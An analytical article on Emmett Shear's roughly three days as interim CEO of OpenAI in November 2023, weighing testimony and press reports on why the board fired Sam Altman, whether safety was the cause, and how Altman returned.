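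In 2007 Shear, Kan and two others launched Justin.tv, which began as continuous live video of Kan's life from a camera attached to his head. The site later opened to other people's broadcasts. Video games became the most popular category, and in 2011 the company spun them off as Twitch. Amazon bought Twitch in 2014 for a reported $970 million. Shear ran it until March 2023, when he resigned after the birth of his son. He had led a large internet company through years of growth and a sale but had never run an AI laboratory.

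Shear described his appointment in a post at about 1 a.m. on Monday, which Tech Newsday's *Twitch Co-Founder Emmett Shear Appointed as Interim CEO of OpenAI* (2023) reproduces. He wrote that he had received a call that day inviting him to consider the job, and had accepted after talking to his family and thinking about it for "just a few hours". He did not say who had called. He had been "happily avoiding full time employment", but took the job because he considered OpenAI one of the most important companies in existence and felt he had a duty to help if he could.

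News of Shear's appointment was out before 9 p.m. Pacific time on Sunday, and he had spent a few hours deciding, so the board probably called him by mid-afternoon. Altman was at OpenAI's headquarters that day, and the directors may well have offered Shear the job while Altman was in the building.

### Did the board choose Shear for his views on AI?

Shear had already publicly expressed worry about AI. In an interview four months earlier, he said he generally opposed regulating technology but thought the kind of intelligence AI developers were working towards was "intrinsically a dangerous thing". He put the chance of disaster at 5 to 50 percent, which he said "should cause you to shit your pants". He also wanted developers to slow down work on advanced AI for safety reasons.

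Shear's figure of 5 to 50 percent was his estimate of what AI researchers call p(doom), the probability that AI eventually causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Tech Newsday describes the outcome he had in mind as far worse than global warming and possibly extending to extinction. The estimate was about the future of AI as a whole, not ChatGPT or anything else OpenAI was selling in 2023. Someone who gives a range that wide is mostly saying that he doesn't know the probability, but that even 5 percent is too high.

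Tech Newsday suggested that the interview might be "one key" to why the board chose Shear. The Information thought Amodei would have made some sense as CEO, because he had left OpenAI over worries that it was commercialising its technology too quickly. On this reading, the board wanted someone to slow OpenAI down, and chose Shear after Amodei refused.

This is possible, but it is an inference from what the two men believed. In their reported testimony, Toner and Sutskever do not explain why the board settled on Shear. The others on the list also fit the theory badly. Wang's company made its money by supplying AI developers with data, so it would probably have lost business in a slowdown, and Friedman was not known for wanting one. Shear wrote that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models.

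Shear's appointment is weak evidence of what the directors were looking for, because they approached several people and he was the one who accepted. According to Murati's texts, they wanted a new chief executive in place that night. Shear had run a big technology company, had no other full-time job, and could start within hours. The directors may also have liked his views on AI, but his experience and availability were good reasons to call him regardless.

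## Was Shear right that the firing was not about safety, and what did he do in office?

A few hours after taking the job, Shear commented publicly on why the board had fired Altman. In a post on X at 1:01 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 20 November, Shear (2023) wrote that he had "checked on the reasoning behind the change" before accepting. He continued, "The board did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety", and called its reasoning "completely different from that". He added that he was "not crazy enough to take this job" without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models.

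The last part was meant to reassure anyone who suspected that the board had hired him to slow OpenAI down. His claim about safety was narrower than it looked, because the word "specific" did not rule out that safety had mattered more generally. People replied asking what the board's reasoning had been.

The post mainly set out a plan for his first 30 days. He would hire an independent investigator to look into "the entire process leading up to this point" and write a full report. He would keep talking to employees, partners, investors and customers, and share what he learned. He would also rebuild the management team, which had lost its chief executive, its president and several senior researchers. Depending on the results, he might push for "significant governance changes". He bluntly criticized the board that had just hired him, writing that the removal had been "handled very badly". The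 plan is a little at odds with the postscript, in which he ruled out one cause of the firing before the investigation had begun.

Others also ruled out safety. In his Saturday memo, Lightcap told staff that the decision had nothing to do with OpenAI's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" and called it a breakdown in communication, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter article. In December 2023 Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the issue was a lack of trust, not AI safety, as Fortune (2023) reported. Lightcap wanted Altman back and Toner had voted to remove him, so their agreement is some evidence that safety was not the reason.

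### The six incidents

The most specific sworn evidence comes from McCauley's deposition, in an extract that Heath published. A lawyer asked her about six incidents one at a time, and she confirmed that each had been a factor:

- Altman had dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board. McCauley said that the failure to add independent members and a safety member "exacerbated our concerns".
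- He had said that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. This was a committee, run jointly with Microsoft, that reviewed models before release. It had approved only one of the three, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey.
- He had not told the directors that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without the committee's review.
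- He had not told them before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said in a 2024 interview that the board learned about it on Twitter, Fortune reported.
- He had falsely claimed that McCauley thought Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He had falsely said that OpenAI's legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of the model, did not need the committee's review. McCauley said the directors "saw screenshots to that effect".

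The lawyer supplied the descriptions, including the word "misrepresentation", and McCauley mostly answered yes, so her testimony is better evidence of what bothered the directors than of what Altman did. The last item has some support from Murati, who also testified that Altman had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the committee's review, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. The ChatGPT complaint seems weaker, because OpenAI had treated the launch as a low-key research preview and many of its employees did not notice it.

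Four of the six incidents involve safety: the missing safety director, the GPT-4 approvals, the India test and GPT-4 Turbo. But none was a dispute about how dangerous a model was. Even if the directors had believed the models were all harmless, they could still have objected to being told that a committee had approved something when it hadn't.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made a similar point at the trial. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said a board could not accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe (The Mendocino Voice). He was a paid witness for Musk, though his reasoning doesn't depend on who paid him, and he was not testifying about whether the assumed facts were true.

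The directors also had a safety reason to care about honesty. Apart from Sutskever, they did not work in the laboratory, so they depended on what managers told them. According to courtroom notes by Lopatto (2026), Toner said in her deposition that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", and that the safety committee's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. With tests that rough, an outside director could not easily judge a model's safety herself. She could ask whether the committee had reviewed it, but if the chief executive's answer was unreliable, she had very little else to go on. McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise.

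### Complaints that had little to do with safety

Some of the directors' other complaints fit Shear's statement better. Toner testified that D'Angelo had been at a dinner where people asked him about OpenAI's startup fund. D'Angelo emailed the board to find out how it worked, and the directors learned that Altman owned it. They were concerned that Altman had not disclosed this, because he was supposed to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

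Altman also suggested giving several hundred thousand dollars to the political campaign of Will Hurd, a former director and congressman whom he expected to rejoin the board. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner told him this seemed very inappropriate, and he dropped the idea. Toner took it as a sign of "total disregard for the board's independence". McCauley spoke of a "toxic culture" in which others were copying Altman's dishonesty.

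All this is consistent with Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause". The directors seem to have acted on the accumulated complaints, so it is hard to say how much any one of them contributed.

Scott gave a simpler explanation in his Sunday email, according to Internal Tech Emails. He attributed the firing to Sutskever's falling-out with Altman "over a variety of issues" and called this Microsoft's "best understanding of what was going on".

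There was friction between Altman and Sutskever before the firing. In October, Altman promoted another researcher to the same level as Sutskever, who saw it as a slight, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. Two people told the reporters that Sutskever then warned several directors he might quit. Sutskever's lawyer called this "categorically false".

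Scott's explanation could account for Sutskever's vote, which the three outside directors needed. It does not explain their own votes, and their complaints went back to 2022. The October promotion cannot fully explain Sutskever's vote either, because he testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year.

### How far Shear's statement holds

On the evidence published so far, Shear was right that the board did not fire Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. Nobody has testified that the directors wanted to stop a particular model and Altman refused. But Shear went too far in calling the board's reasoning "completely different", because several of the incidents that destroyed the directors' trust in Altman were about safety checks, and they thought that trust mattered partly because of the dangers of AI.

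Shear made a broader claim a month later in Mercury's *If AI were up to Emmett Shear* (2023). Asked whether the dispute had been between AI factions, he said he didn't think Altman and the board differed significantly about "timelines, danger, or anything like that", and that he had seen no evidence that such differences were the cause.

This claim is more doubtful than the one in the original post. Toner had published a paper that was more favorable to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's, and Murati had texted Altman that the directors didn't want his "hand on agi". The directors and Altman may have agreed about how dangerous AI could become but disagreed about whom to trust with it. Shear also had only a couple of very busy days to find out what everyone believed.

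In the same interview, Shear said he had been consulting for Anthropic before he went to OpenAI. The directors had been discussing a merger with Anthropic that weekend, so this might be how his name came up, although nobody has said so.

### Monday: Microsoft's offer and the staff letter

Shear's post described OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft as strong. But late on Sunday, Microsoft had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there (Gordon, 2023, *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*). Altman later wrote that he had decided to join Microsoft on Sunday evening, when "it was clear that was the best path for me and the team" (quoted in Taylor, 2023, *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman’s replacement*).

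Nadella also offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman, according to The Verge (2026). This would have been expensive, since Lightcap estimated the employees' equity at $25 billion to $29 billion, about twice the $13 billion that Microsoft had pledged to invest in OpenAI altogether. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence also saw a high legal risk in hiring most of the staff. Nadella told CNBC that Altman might still go back to OpenAI, Fortune (2023) reported. So Microsoft may never have wanted to carry out the plan in full. But the offer let employees threaten to leave without worrying much about where they would go.

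On Monday morning, OpenAI employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman. They threatened to move to Microsoft's new team if it did not. About 745 of the 770 employees eventually signed, which would have left Shear with about 25 if they had all gone.

Murati and Sutskever had both signed the letter by 8:33 a.m. Pacific, when *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (Meyer, 2023) covered it, seven and a half hours after Shear's post. Sutskever, who had announced Shear's appointment to the staff the night before, wrote on X that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions. By Monday morning, the collapse he later said he had feared was no longer just a warning from executives who wanted Altman back.

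The directors do not seem to have expected a revolt on this scale. BNN Bloomberg (2023) cites one person as saying that supporters of the firing had not foreseen how quickly so many employees would rally to Altman. The same article connects the letter to the lack of a clear explanation for his removal. Shear could not give one, although his postscript implied that he had heard the reason.

The letter also ruined most of Shear's 30-day plan. He could hardly rebuild the management team while its remaining members were asking for Altman back, and a month was far too long to wait for an investigator's report. In January 2024, Altman and Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, both credited his return to pressure from the staff, according to *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’* (Pringle, 2024).

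### Shear's threat to resign

Makanju told employees in a memo on Monday that the company was in "intense discussions" with Altman, Shear and the board. Bloomberg's *Sam Altman, OpenAI Board Open Talks to Negotiate His Possible Return* (2023), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that by Tuesday Shear had told people close to OpenAI that he did not plan to stay unless the board explained clearly, in writing, why it had fired Altman. Its sources said he had been "left in the dark".

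*The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* has a stronger version, in which Shear threatened to resign unless the board provided evidence of Altman's wrongdoing. This is a different demand, because the directors could have explained in writing why they no longer trusted Altman without proving that he had done anything wrong. Bloomberg's version is probably better, because its reporters cited people familiar with the talks while the talks were still under way.

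Both versions are hard to reconcile with Shear's claim that he had checked the reasoning before he took the job. Most likely, he had asked on Sunday and received a short answer. A director could have told him in a sentence that the problem was trust and not a safety dispute. That would have been enough for him to write the postscript, but not enough to satisfy 770 employees who wanted examples. If he knew nothing, the postscript was misleading.

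The demand for a *written* explanation supports this. Murati had texted Altman on Sunday that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons", so they were willing to explain themselves to at least one interim CEO in conversation. A document was riskier for them because it could leak, expose Murati as a source, or turn up in a lawsuit.

Shear may also have been using the threat as leverage. The directors had already gone through two chief executives in three days, and would have struggled to find another willing to run a company whose staff were about to leave. Alternatively, the unnamed sources, some of whom probably wanted Altman back, may have made him sound more disillusioned than he was. No published account establishes whether the board gave Shear anything in writing.

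### The talks and the deal

While he was reportedly threatening to leave, Shear was also negotiating for the board. Bloomberg reported on Tuesday that he represented D'Angelo and the other directors in the talks, while Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, represented Altman. Bret Taylor was playing "more of a neutral role", though several people expected him to join the new board. Shear had no part in the firing and had already criticised how the board handled it, so he could discuss Altman's return without defending the original decision. This probably made him a better negotiator than any of the directors would have been.

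The same article says the directors had largely refused to engage with Altman until Monday. This conflicts with reports of weekend talks and with Altman's text to Nadella on Saturday morning about a board call. The article's sources may have meant that the directors had not seriously bargained with Altman in person, or they may have been blaming the board for the delay. The texts are better evidence, and they suggest Monday's talks were a second attempt at a deal.

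The investment firms that had wanted Altman back over the weekend were still pushing for his return, along with Khosla Ventures. One person told Bloomberg that people were trying to finish before Thanksgiving on Thursday so that employees would not spend the holiday wondering whether they had jobs.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, Pacific time, OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive. Taylor would chair a new initial board with Larry Summers and D'Angelo, and McCauley, Sutskever and Toner would leave. Brockman also returned to the company. Neither he nor Altman got his board seat back, although one proposal that day would have put Altman on a transitional board. Altman had earlier wanted the old board to clear him, but he accepted an internal investigation into his conduct.

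Shear endorsed the result that night, writing that he was "deeply pleased by this result" after about 72 "very intense hours of work", and that it was the path that "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved". His figure of 72 hours is high. The board probably called him by mid-afternoon on Sunday, and news of the agreement was out before 11 p.m. on Tuesday, about 56 hours later.

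Shear didn't explain in the post how Altman's return maximised safety. He may have meant that the alternative was worse. If nearly all the staff had gone to Microsoft, the same people would have been building the same technology under an ordinary company's board, with no charity in control. This is a reasonable argument for the deal, but it would support almost any agreement that kept the staff at OpenAI, and it does not show that the new board would supervise Altman better than the old one had.

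The investigation was the part of Shear's plan that came closest to being carried out. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Shear had promised a full report on the process, but OpenAI never released a written one.

### Shear's own account

Shear has been modest in public about his part. The interviewer, Segan, introduces him in *Emmett Shear on AI’s culture wars* as the man who "had negotiated to bring Altman back" within 72 hours. Shear wrote in his farewell post only that he was glad to have been "a part of the solution", and in the two-part interview he does not describe the talks or mention a threat to resign. The evidence that he was a central negotiator therefore comes mainly from Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

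When Mercury asked Shear what governance changes he had been considering, he said that he "never reached the end of that". He trusted Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo to rebuild the board. He would not say that the old structure was bound to fail, since "even well-designed systems fail sometimes", but he doubted that OpenAI had been wise to experiment so much with its governance.

He also said he was "not that into slowing down right now", because he thought AI was still too far from human-level intelligence for a pause to be useful. If he already thought this in November, people who expected him to halt OpenAI's work were probably wrong, but he left office too soon for anyone to find out.
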